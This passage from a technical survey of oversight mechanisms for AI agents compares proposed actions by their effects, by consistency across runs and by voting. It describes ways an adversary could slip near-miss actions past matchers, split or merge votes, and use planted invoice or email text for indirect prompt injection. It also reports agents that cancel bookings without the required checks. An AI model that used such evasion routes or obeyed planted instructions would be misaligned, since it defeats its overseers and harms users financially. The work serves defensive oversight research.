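Ferns and colleagues show how much bisimilarity depends on the reward in an example with four states and one action. Only one state can have a reward above 0. If its reward is also 0, all four states are bisimilar. Any positive reward puts that state in a group of its own, and the other three then separate according to how likely they are to reach it.

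An overseer can replace the reward with whatever needs protecting. If only the total that Northwind receives matters, variants (a), (b) and (f) all count as the same action as the original call. If the payment also has to close the right invoice, (b) counts as a different action whenever the new memo names another invoice. If the bank charges a fee per transfer, (f) also counts as different. Recursive Semantic Divergence instead replaces the reward with entailment between the actions' descriptions, so it no longer measures effects directly.

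Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a system like a bank, so practical matchers run each action once, from a single state, and compare whatever effects they recorded.

### Comparing databases after a run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline by the effects of their actions. A conversation passes if the final database is identical to a goal database and the agent's messages contain any required information, such as the size of a refund. The agent can look up anything along the way and phrase its messages freely. The test works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, so the designers rewrote ambiguous instructions and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find problems.

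An unchanged database can also be the goal, as when the agent should refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. τ-bench's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds separate checks on what the agent communicated and which actions it took.

Comparing whole databases fails when software generates random identifiers, because two correct runs then never match. *AgentSkiller* (2026) instead compares how each run changed the starting state. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does the same for copies of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar. It records every table before and after the run, then sorts the differences into rows added, rows deleted, and rows that kept their key but changed their contents.

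Benchmarks differ on what to do with extra changes. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) passes an agent whose changes include all the required ones, even if it also made others. Pysklo and colleagues fail an agent for any change the task doesn't call for, except in fields they list as ignored, such as the time of the last update. An approval gate needs the stricter rule, because the looser one would pass an agent that pays Northwind as required but also pays somebody else.

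### Dry runs and copies

A benchmark can check the effects of an agent's actions after it finishes, but a gate must assess them before they happen. One option is a dry run, in which the tool reports what a call would change without changing it. The report is only as accurate as the tool's prediction. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) compared agents' scores in an environment that really changed with their scores in one that only simulated the expected changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.8 in the real environment and 66.7 in the simulated one, because failures such as invalid writes and missing files didn't show up in the simulation.

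A program can compare two actions without predicting their effects by making two copies of the environment in the same state, running one action in each, and comparing the changes. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, supports this kind of branching and keeps alternative actions from interfering with each other. Both copies need the same clock and the same source of random numbers, or the comparison will include differences that neither action caused.

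Copies are often incomplete. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reports that its database clones only partly record some kinds of object and some large tables. In its duplicated Notion workspaces, linked views can hide or alter the state that the evaluator is meant to check.

### The payment example, row by row

Suppose the company's account starts with 20,000 dollars, Northwind's starts with 5,000, and "northwind-2" is a different supplier. The table shows the balances after each variant and the rows it adds to the bank's list of payments. Variant (e) includes both the original payment and its repeat.

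| Variant | Company | Northwind | Another account | Payments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original call | 18,800 | 6,200 | No change | One of 1,200 |
| (a) Other order, 1200.00 | 18,800 | 6,200 | No change | One of 1,200 |
| (b) Memo reworded | 18,800 | 6,200 | No change | One of 1,200, other memo |
| (c) Payee "northwind-2" | 18,800 | 5,000 | +1,200 | One of 1,200 |
| (d) Amount 12000 | 8,000 | 17,000 | No change | One of 12,000 |
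| (e) Identical call again | 17,600 | 7,400 | No change | Two of 1,200 |
| (f) Two calls of 600 | 18,800 | 6,200 | No change | Two of 600 |
| (g) Address book changed | 18,800 | 5,000 | +1,200 | One of 1,200 |

If the matcher ignores the payments' identifiers and timestamps, (a) matches the original in every column. A matcher that compares only balances also accepts (b) and (f), while one that compares every row rejects both.

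The result for (e) depends on the starting point. The second call moves 1,200 dollars and adds one row relative to the state just before it, as the first call did. A matcher that compares each call's own changes would therefore count the repeat as the same as the original. To distinguish them, the matcher has to measure from the state at the time of approval, which gives a total of 2,400 dollars after the second call. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, catches duplicate records by comparing the final database with a reference, field by field.

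No one can catch variant (g) by reading the call, but comparing effects shows the money reaching another account. This works only if the copy includes the changed address book. A preview run on a copy from before the change would show the payment going to Northwind.

### What the snapshot leaves out

Comparing effects can catch errors that a reader of the conversation misses. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks and had a language model judge the transcripts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read,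 and a stronger judge passed 6.

A rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred caught all 11. It succeeded partly because it was given the correct answer to whether the task called for a change, information that a live service often lacks. The rule also cannot detect a change to the wrong record.

Comparing databases also misses some effects, chiefly those involving information. An agent that reads every customer's file leaves the same rows behind as one that reads none. The comparison also misses messages to outsiders. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them and they don't affect its score. But for an overseer, a notification can be the most serious effect because nobody can take it back. Logging each read and outgoing message as a row, with its contents and recipient, closes these gaps by making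 them part of the state.

The final state also doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds for its action. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, and some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the database still ends up correct. Across six models, between 8% and 17% of runs that changed data skipped such a check but reached the correct final state. These near-misses are lucky outcomes, not actions designed to fool a matcher. For an overseer, cancelling is the same action with or without the check, but the risks differ, so the matcher should also compare the earlier lookups.

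Scheduling a transfer for next month leaves today's balances unchanged. Bisimulation would distinguish this action from one that schedules nothing, because it compares every future step. A snapshot taken today would reveal the difference only if it included the list of scheduled jobs. Timing can matter even when the final state is the same, for example if one payment arrives before a deadline and the other after it. A snapshot of the company's own database also can't show what happened at the bank.

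### When the action is a program

Agents often act by writing and running scripts, and no checker can decide for every pair of scripts whether they behave the same. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program *P* eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It would compare a program that only prints 0 with one that runs *P*, discards its output and then prints 0. The two behave the same if and only if *P* stops. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of programs' behavior, except those that all programs have or none do.

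An overseer rarely needs an answer for every possible input, so the theorem is only a limited obstacle. If two scripts have a ten-second time limit and will run on one known state, a program can run each in a separate copy of that state and compare the results. The answer is certain only for that state and the effects recorded in the copies. It may not hold if the state changes before the real run.

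Testing two scripts on more states makes the comparison cover more cases, but agreement on every tested state doesn't prove that the scripts are equivalent. If they differ on a share *p* of states, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 tests, that is about 5% when *p* is 1%, but 97% when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Someone designing a near-miss action can make *p* as small as they like.

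Differences caused by honest mistakes can show up just as rarely. *SeQLean* describes two database queries that differ only in whether they use "less than" or "less than or equal to". Random testing reveals the difference only if a test database contains a record that falls exactly on the boundary and meets the queries' other conditions.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Restricted languages allow stronger methods than random testing. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) compares database queries using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Suppose one query selects rows with `id > 1` and another selects rows with `id > 2`. The solver starts with a table of one row with an unknown `id`, looks for a value that makes the results differ, and finds 2, which only the first query selects. If no such value existed, it would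 try two rows, then three, up to a limit.

They applied this to 1,533 questions from BIRD, a benchmark for translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. BIRD accepts a query if it returns the same rows as a human-written reference on one test database. For each query that passed, the solver searched for another database, with at most five rows per table, on which the query and the reference returned different rows. When it found one, it took less than four seconds on average. The measured accuracy of ten leading systems fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top-ranked system dropped to third.

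Many of these false matches, however, came from errors in the reference queries. In a manual check of 50 of the top-ranked system's queries, the reference was wrong more often than not. One reference was meant to exclude two normal test results, "-" and "+-", but a logic error made it exclude only the first. It still returned the right patient on BIRD's test database. A formal comparison can show that two queries differ, but someone still has to decide which one is right.

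A limit of five rows can miss differences between queries, although Klopfenstein and colleagues found few further differences beyond three rows. Some cases in *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* needed more than a thousand. *VeriEQL* (2024), the checker Klopfenstein and colleagues built on, settled over 70% of 24,455 query pairs, but its verdict of "equivalent" also holds only up to the chosen size.

*SeQLean* is designed to produce proofs that hold for databases of any size. For example, it can prove that a filter keeping only groups of numbers with a variance of at least zero removes nothing, which VeriEQL could confirm only for tables of up to three rows. But *SeQLean* leaves many pairs without a verdict. It proved 112 of 393 equivalent pairs from Calcite, an open-source query optimizer. On a smaller set from the research literature, it proved 27 of 35 equivalent pairs and found counterexamples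 for 15 of 29 different ones. A gate that uses such a prover has to refuse every undecided pair or send it to a person.

A proof is also reliable only if its model of the database is accurate. On the Calcite pairs, the search returned 15 counterexamples, all caused by flaws in the model. Both *SeQLean* and the BIRD comparison treat a query's result as a set, which ignores duplicate rows. After variant (e), a query that lists the payee and amount of every payment returns two identical rows, and a query that removes duplicates returns one. These checkers would treat the queries as equivalent because the results are equal as sets, but the amounts add up to 2,400 in the first result and 1,200 in the second. For financial records, the checker should count the copies of each row. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers this option alongside comparison as sets.

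Two queries may be equivalent only because of some fact about the data, such as that the total always equals quantity times price. *SeQLean* lets the database's owners declare such facts and lists each one in the theorem that relies on it. An overseer can then check that the facts hold before accepting the match. *SpotIt+* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise adds constraints to its search, to exclude differences that appear only in impossible databases, such as ones with negative ages.

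### Near-miss actions that behave well when tested

To get past a matcher that compares effects, an adversary has to find an action whose effect differs only in ways the matcher doesn't check. Rewording a call or adding a look-alike character doesn't help. The difference may lie outside the recorded state, as with a message that isn't logged in any table, or it may appear only under conditions the test didn't include, such as a later date, a larger balance, or the real environment rather than a copy.

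Wider snapshots help with the first kind. The matcher should record reads, outgoing messages and scheduled jobs, and treat any unexplained change as a difference. In the copy, the action should be able to reach the outside only through channels that the matcher logs. The matcher can't record everything, so the designer should start with irreversible effects.

For the second kind, the test states should include values on either side of every limit in the script, and the overseer should choose some of them only after the agent has submitted its action. Copies should look as much like the real system as possible. Databases allow a stronger remedy, similar to running the canonical form of a call. The system runs the script once, in a copy, and then applies the recorded changes to the real database, so a script that would have behaved differently in the real environment never runs there. Before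 applying the changes, the system has to check that the rows they depend on haven't changed in the meantime. This doesn't work for emails or bank transfers, which take effect outside the database.

Restricting the language in which agents can act reduces both kinds. For example, a script can't wait for a date if it can't read the clock, or send a message if it has no network access. The narrowest option is a fixed set of tools, each with documented effects. An agent limited to `send_payment` can still pay the wrong supplier, but it can't hide that payment deep in a long script.

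## Repeated runs and voting among sampled actions

An overseer can run an agent several times on the same task and give the task to a person if the runs disagree, since disagreement may mean the agent is about to fail. A program can also sample several candidates for the agent's next action, count them as votes, and carry out only the most common one.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose a bill-paying agent usually reads the invoice, checks the company's balance, then pays Northwind. The table compares that run with two others. In one, the agent checks the balance before reading the invoice, then makes the same payment. In the other, it keeps the usual order but pays "northwind-2".

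| Measure | Lookups swapped | Wrong payee |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences of tool names | 2 | 1 |
| Similarity of tool-name sequences, by edit distance | 0.33 | 1 |
| Agreement on arguments, step by step | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Set of tools used | Same | Same |
| Frequency of each tool | Same | Same |

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Yagubyan divides it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity. Swapping the two lookups takes two substitutions in a sequence of three, so the similarity is 1/3.

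To compare arguments, Yagubyan pairs the calls by step and divides the number of name-value pairs two calls share by the number that appear in either. The payments to "northwind" and "northwind-2" share an amount, a currency and a memo, which gives 3/5 for that step and 0.87 for the run. A reworded memo would also give 3/5, so this measure can't distinguish between variants (b) and (c) of the payment example.

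Three of the measures in the table rate the harmless swap as a bigger departure than the wrong payee, and none does the reverse.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

The swapped lookups score badly on arguments because the measure pairs calls by their position in the run. At step two, one agent has read the invoice and the other hasn't, so they are making different decisions. Recursive Semantic Divergence has the same weakness. *GraphACM*, from October 2026, instead compares actions that agents took in the same state.

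The method merges all the runs of a task into one graph. Each node is a state, and each arrow is an action leading to the next state. A state includes what the agent has learned as well as its surroundings. In AppWorld, for example, a state consists of the successful calls that changed data and the lookups that returned an answer. If two runs reach the same state at different steps, they share a node, and the method compares the actions that follow.

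Let *n* be the number of runs that reach state *v*. The consistency of that state is the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there:

*S*(*v*) = (pairs that agree) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Two actions agree only if their names and all their arguments match. If a run visits a state more than once, the method uses the run's last action there.

One ALFWorld task was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs began by looking around, and the other five went straight to a countertop. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and each group of five contains 10 agreeing pairs. The state's consistency is the share of pairs that agree, which is 20 of 45, or 0.44. An agent that chooses each action with probability 0.5 will average 0.5 over many sets of ten runs, because some sets split unevenly and score higher. A seven-to-three split gives 24 agreeing pairs, or 0.53.

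The ten runs contained 60 actions, which the method merged into 11 states and 14 arrows. Agreement was 0.60 after the agents looked around and 0.80 at the first countertop. All ten runs converged at the second countertop and contained the same actions from there. The graph shows where the early disagreement occurred, which was harmless because every run succeeded.

A score for the whole task weights each state by the number of runs that reached it:

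*S* = (sum of *n* × *S*(*v*) over all states) / (total actions in all runs)

A state that only one run reached counts as zero. Dividing by the total number of actions matters because failed runs can be much longer than successful ones. In ALFWorld, failed runs lasted 46–48 steps and successful ones 15–23, so without the division the failed tasks would have looked more consistent.

The whole-task score still ranks the payment runs wrongly. If the order of lookups doesn't count as part of the state, the swapped run and the usual run disagree at the start, pass through different states, and agree on the payment, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. The run with the wrong payee scores higher, at 4/6, or 0.67, because it agrees with the usual run on both lookups and disagrees only on the payment. An overseer should therefore look at the state just before the payment, where the swapped run scores 1 and the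 run with the wrong payee scores 0.

### Which measures predict success

*GraphACM* tested its whole-task score with three models and three benchmarks, using ten runs per task. It counted a task as a success if at least half the runs succeeded. The score's average AUROC was 0.811, against 0.729 for step-by-step agreement on arguments, the best rival measure of consistency. The score ranked first or tied for first in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and second in the other three.

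The competing measures often failed because they gave nearly every task the same score. Counting distinct sequences was close to guessing on AppWorld, with AUROCs from 0.476 to 0.531, because runs there have so many chances to differ that almost any two sequences are distinct. Comparing the sets of actions failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, because the sets barely differ. Nearly every run there involves searching, clicking on a product, choosing options and buying, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5 with all three models.

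Most of the drop to 0.794 when GraphACM ignores arguments came from ALFWorld, where the AUROC for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.907 to 0.807. Ignoring arguments improved results on AppWorld by only 0.002 to 0.011. The paper suggests that strict matching counted minor parameter differences there as disagreement, but gains that small could be chance.

In Yagubyan's 19 tool-calling tasks, by contrast, agents were right 90.2% of the time when the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, and 61.2% when it was lower. Agreement on arguments may have failed to predict success partly because the scoring checked only the main arguments against expected patterns, so most other variation couldn't affect the result. Pairing calls by step also adds noise that GraphACM avoids.

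The studies also disagree about how well an agent's stated confidence works compared with consistency. In *GraphACM*, stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.769, better than every rival measure of consistency. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that stated confidence was close to guessing (0.48 to 0.55), while consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74. For oversight, consistency has the advantage that an agent can't raise it just by claiming to be sure.

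### Acting only when the runs agree

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, for 8,000 runs. The agents could search for documents, read them and give an answer. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model. Models were right on 82–87% of questions with at most two sequences, and on 41–65% of those with four or more. Much of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. After controlling for difficulty, Mehta still found a link between fewer sequences and higher accuracy for three of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

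The study then compared two ways of using three runs. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one point.

Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to systematic errors. A bad early search can commit the whole run to a wrong answer, and if most runs make the same search, voting selects that answer. Disagreement among runs can still be a reason to stop, and for a payment, asking the owner usually does much less harm than sending money to the wrong account.

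Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests a monitor that checks only those steps. Such a monitor would find many differences that don't matter. In Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.60. The monitor would also miss the wrong payee in the example above, because the payment is the third step.

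### Clinical orders that changed while the score did not

An agent's benchmark score can stay the same while its actions change. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as agents that order tests, medicines and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. Each model ran five times on each of 50 tasks at each of two levels of randomness, for 1,000 runs in total.

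With more randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all of them. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 28, the runs that placed an order recorded different codes, values or doses. For example, one task called for recording a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper reading, another entered 118 under that code, and a third entered 77 under it.

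In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave the same verdict all five times, almost always "fail". Across both models and both settings, there were 38 tasks where the orders changed but the verdict didn't, and 36 of them failed every time. In the other two, only a label changed. The study therefore shows that agents can fail in different ways and get the same score, but it doesn't show capable agents succeeding with different orders.

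The counts depend on the matching rule. For clinical content, Bellibatlu and colleagues ignored timestamps, workflow status and the readable label beside each code, so "Orthopaedic surgical referral" matched "Orthopedic surgery referral" when the codes were equal. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 8B had no differences in clinical content with less randomness, but comparing the labels too would have produced differences in 10 of 21 tasks.

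They did treat orders sent to different addresses as different actions, with good reason. When they sent an identical order to two addresses on the record server, one created the order and the other rejected it. The benchmark doesn't forward orders to the server, and it tells the agent that both succeeded. A matcher that compared only the contents of the orders would have treated a referral the server creates and one it rejects as the same action.

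Some measures also depend on the number of runs. Suppose an agent places one particular unusual order in 10% of its runs and its usual order in the rest. A set of five runs will contain a disagreement about 41% of the time, and a set of ten about 65%, although the agent is the same. The share of pairs of runs that disagree averages 18% in both cases, so it can be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report this share.

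### Forced agreement and consistent failure

Agreement between actions reveals nothing about an agent when the task allows no alternative. For example, an agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove such calls before comparing different models. They treat a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and compare only optional tool calls, such as looking up the booking before cancelling it.

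An overseer can do the same with repeated runs of one agent, but only for tool names. In a task that requires a payment, `send_payment` is mandatory, but the overseer still wants to compare the payees. The rule will also classify an unnecessary step, such as checking the balance, as mandatory if every successful run happens to include it.

On WebShop, GraphACM's scores were only weakly related to success, and agents behaved very consistently on some tasks they never solved. The paper suggests that the shop's fixed sequence of steps makes unsuccessful runs look alike.

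Agents can also be consistently wrong when they have a choice. In Mehta's study, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had at most two distinct action sequences across repeated runs and a wrong majority answer. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, so variation between runs revealed a smaller share of the more consistent model's errors.

Some of these apparent failures were grading errors. On the hardest questions, the grader marked 52 of 61 consistent results wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The grader failed to match these answers to the reference, which made the agent look confidently wrong.

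Voting increases consistency but does not necessarily improve the decision. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) took majority votes over the tool sequences of five runs and compared the results of separate votes. In the two reported comparisons, voting raised a model's agreement with itself by 0.078 and 0.071, but raised agreement between languages by 0.052 and 0.053. An overseer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore measure it before the vote.

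### Counting votes

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the usual form of voting, called self-consistency, in 2022 for reasoning problems. They had a model solve a problem several times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

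A vote among sampled actions often depends on the matcher, whereas a vote on a mathematics problem rarely does, because numbers are easy to compare. Suppose the bill-paying agent samples its next action ten times. Four samples hold the invoice for review, in identical words. The other six pay it, but with three different memo wordings, two samples each. Under exact matching, "hold" wins with four votes against two for each version of "pay", even though most samples pay the invoice. If the matcher ignores the memo, "pay" wins 6–4.

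The table adds another set of ten samples, in which four hold the invoice, three pay "northwind" and three pay "northwind-2", all with the same memo.

| Matching rule | Three memo wordings | Two payees |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments | Hold, 4–2–2–2 | Hold, 4–3–3 |
| All arguments except the memo | Pay, 6–4 | Hold, 4–3–3 |
| Tool name only | Pay, 6–4 | Pay, 6–4 |

Matching on the tool name alone gives the payment six votes, even though no payee has more than three. The program then has to pick one of the six calls to run, which determines who gets paid. Ignoring only the memo avoids both mistakes, as long as the memo doesn't affect which invoice the supplier closes.

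A false non-match can also elect the wrong action by splitting the votes for a rival action. In the example, exact matching happens to favor the cautious choice. But if four samples paid the invoice in identical words and six held it, each with a differently worded reason, exact matching would send the payment even though most samples held the invoice.

The matcher also changes how much the samples appear to agree. With exact matching, 9 of the 45 pairs agree, a score of 0.20. If the matcher ignores the memo, 21 pairs agree, a score of 0.47. An overseer who compares agents by these scores has to use the same matcher for all of them.

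### Splitting and merging votes on purpose

An adversary may be able to influence the samples, for example through text in an invoice that the agent reads. If the matcher compares a field that doesn't affect the outcome, any variation in that field splits the votes of honest samples. This helps the adversary because a smaller group of identical actions can then win. With ten samples, four identical actions are enough if no other group has more than three. The main remedy is to remove irrelevant fields from the comparison.

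If an action needs more than half of all samples to win, rather than only the most votes, a minority action can't win because the other votes were split. Under that rule, exact matching would select neither "hold" nor any of the payments, and the program would ask the owner. An adversary can still block a decision by splitting the votes, which is a nuisance but doesn't send money.

Merging exploits a matcher that is too loose. The adversary's action joins the group of a popular action, gains its votes, and may be the one the program runs. Groups built from similarity scores are especially vulnerable because similarity isn't transitive. The matcher should require exact matches on the fields that determine an action's effect. The program can then build the final call from the fields that the whole group shares and fill in the memo from a fixed template, so no single sample controls what runs.

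Neither remedy helps if text planted in the invoice leads the agent to choose the wrong action in most samples. The vote then correctly identifies the action the agent favors, but that action is wrong. Drawing more samples from the same model with the same invoice won't fix this.

### Systems that vote on every step

The largest published example of voting on each step uses exact matching. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. The test used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini for every move and finished without an error.

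For each move, MAKER collects samples until one answer leads every other by *k* votes, with *k* = 3 in the full test. An answer consists of a move and the resulting positions of the disks, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all wrong samples give the same answer (the worst case), the chance that the correct one wins is:

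1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With a 1% error rate and *k* = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is only about one in three. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance is about 99.9%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two samples were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. As one remedy, they discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. An earlier version had repaired the formatting instead, which let more shared mistakes into the vote. Even in the final run, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

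Exact matching suits this puzzle because each move consists of a disk and two pegs, and the prompt gives the strategy, so every step has one correct answer. But most agents' actions have several acceptable forms. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could recognize equivalent answers, but leave inexact matching to future work.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had to account for differences in wording because their agents type text into web pages. Their system first checks that two actions are of the same type and act on the same page element. A language model then groups text inputs that mean the same thing, such as "N/A" and "Not found". The model is instructed to keep doubtful cases apart, so it is more likely to split votes between equivalent inputs than to combine votes for different ones.

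Plain voting had mixed results. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, taking ten samples per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% but used nearly ten times as many tokens. Twenty samples did no better than ten. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty.

Lee and colleagues think that votes split between similar actions probably caused that fall. But their system was already merging equivalent actions, so either its cautious merging missed many of them or the fall had another cause. Their test on a third benchmark, GoBrowse, suggests another cause, since merging didn't prevent a decline there. Going from eight samples to sixteen lowered success from 84.5% to 82.1% with merging and from 83.3% to 81.8% without it.

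Using the vote to decide when to seek a second opinion gave better results. The system, called CATTS, runs the winning action if the vote is clear and otherwise asks a language model, the arbiter, to choose among the candidates. It measures clarity by the margin between the top two actions or by entropy, which is higher when votes are more spread out. With five samples, this raised success from 42.4% to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and from 20.2% to 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Those figures use the threshold that worked best on the test tasks. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

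Using the arbiter at every step was less successful because it sometimes overruled a correct consensus. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of tasks in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority at least once, and on 46.9% of the rest.

A problem caused by the matcher may not show up in the margin. In the invoice example with three memo wordings, the margin is 0.2 whether or not the matcher ignores the memo, but the winning action changes. Entropy, using natural logarithms, falls from 1.33 to 0.67 when the matcher ignores the memo. A system could count the votes under two reasonable matching rules and treat the step as contested if the winning actions differ.

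Patel and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr built a system that groups outputs by embedding similarity and adds samples when the vote is close. They calculate that voting among five samples, each with a 5% error rate, reduces the error rate to 0.11% if errors are independent. If one of those five percentage points came from a cause that affects every sample, such as a misleading invoice, voting couldn't reduce the error rate below 1%.

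The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 samples, and a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. The second figure is a 5% error rate divided by 3.4 per million. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The system also treats errors as accidental. Protocols for malicious participants need at least 3*f* + 1 voters to tolerate *f* bad ones, compared with 2*f* + 1 for accidental faults. Grouping actions by their embeddings also makes it easier to deliberately get different actions counted as the same.

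In any of these systems, no sampled action must be carried out until the vote is over. If five copies of an agent each make a payment and then vote on the results, the supplier gets paid five times. Patel and colleagues add protections against repeated execution for steps that use tools.

Some systems use a language model to count the votes as well as match the answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a model to group equivalent final answers, count each group and return the largest, breaking ties in favor of the answer that appears first. That tie rule is harmless for a search question, but for a payment it means that, in a tie, sample order determines which payment the agent makes. In a safer design, the model returns only the groups, and a program counts the answers in each and treats a tie as no decision.

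Another approach selects an action without matching the candidates, so votes can't split or merge. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model reads the task, the history and several candidate actions, but not the reasoning behind them, and selects one to run. This method produces no measure of disagreement, and a persuasive candidate can be selected even if no other sample matches it. An overseer can still compare the candidates with a matcher and send the step to a person when they differ in payee or amount.

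## Re-running the agent without the user's request

Voting can't protect an agent from text that misleads most of its samples. Agents read emails, web pages and invoices that outsiders wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent follows these planted instructions as if its user had given them. For example, an agent that opens an email to check an invoice number might pay the sender. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security group OWASP has ranked this attack as the top risk for applications built on language models three years in a row.

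### The masked run

*MELON* assumes that a successful attack makes the agent's next action depend on the retrieved text and hardly at all on the user's request. The defence runs the agent again with the same text but a neutral request. If the agent proposes the same tool call, the call probably came from the text. Because a match raises the alarm, the dangerous error is judging two calls to be different when they are the same, which would let an attack through.

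At each step, MELON does the following:

1. It joins everything the tools have returned so far into one block of text, and leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
2. It asks the model to summarize this block and to follow any instructions in it. This is the masked run.
3. It adds any tool calls that the masked run proposes to a cache, without executing them.
4. It writes each cached call, and each call that the original run now proposes, as a short text and computes the text's embedding.
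5. It stops the agent if any proposed call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any cached call.

Asking the model to follow instructions exposes the planted ones. If MELON only deleted the user's request, the model might treat the earlier tool results as examples and invent plausible calls. Those calls could differ from the planted one, so MELON would miss the attack, or they could match something the user wanted and cause a false alarm.

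The cache makes it possible to match actions that the two runs take at different times. Suppose the owner asks the agent to read a supplier's email and pay Northwind 1,200 dollars, and the email contains a planted instruction to pay another account. The original run may pay Northwind first and follow the planted instruction later, while the masked run has no other task and follows it immediately. A step-by-step comparison would miss the match, but the cache still holds the masked run's payment when the original run makes the same one.

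A simpler rule would raise the alarm whenever the masked run makes any tool call. *MELON* rejects this rule because the agent in the original run ignores many planted instructions and continues the user's task, so stopping it would be pointless. Yu, Cheng and Liu use the simpler rule in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). They show the retrieved text to a model, and if the model makes a tool call, they either reject the text or have the model delete the part that triggered the call. Deletion answers much of *MELON*'s objection because it lets the run continue. This check, combined with a step that passes on only the data the agent needs, kept average attack success below 1% on three models.

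### Which arguments to compare

MELON compares emails only by their recipients, and payments only by recipient and amount. For every other tool, it compares all the arguments. A model writes a new email body each time, so two emails that carry out the same planted instruction may have little in common except the address. Ignoring the body allows MELON to match them anyway.

The drawback is some extra false alarms. If an attacker plants an instruction to send company files to a colleague whom the user also wants to thank, the thank-you note will match the cached call. Such a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed attack. It is more serious when the harmful part of a call is in a field that MELON ignores, such as an email's CC list. The two runs may agree on that field and differ in the main recipient, and MELON would then detect only the difference. The comparison should therefore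 include every field that determines who receives something. For tools without special treatment, free text can still lower the similarity score, so a designer needs to choose which fields to compare for each tool.

*MELON* justifies using embeddings to compare calls with the example of two emails sent to the same attacker under different subject lines, which exact matching would treat as different. But MELON removes the subject line before it compares the calls, so exact matching on the remaining field would also catch this attack.

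### Results on GPT-4o

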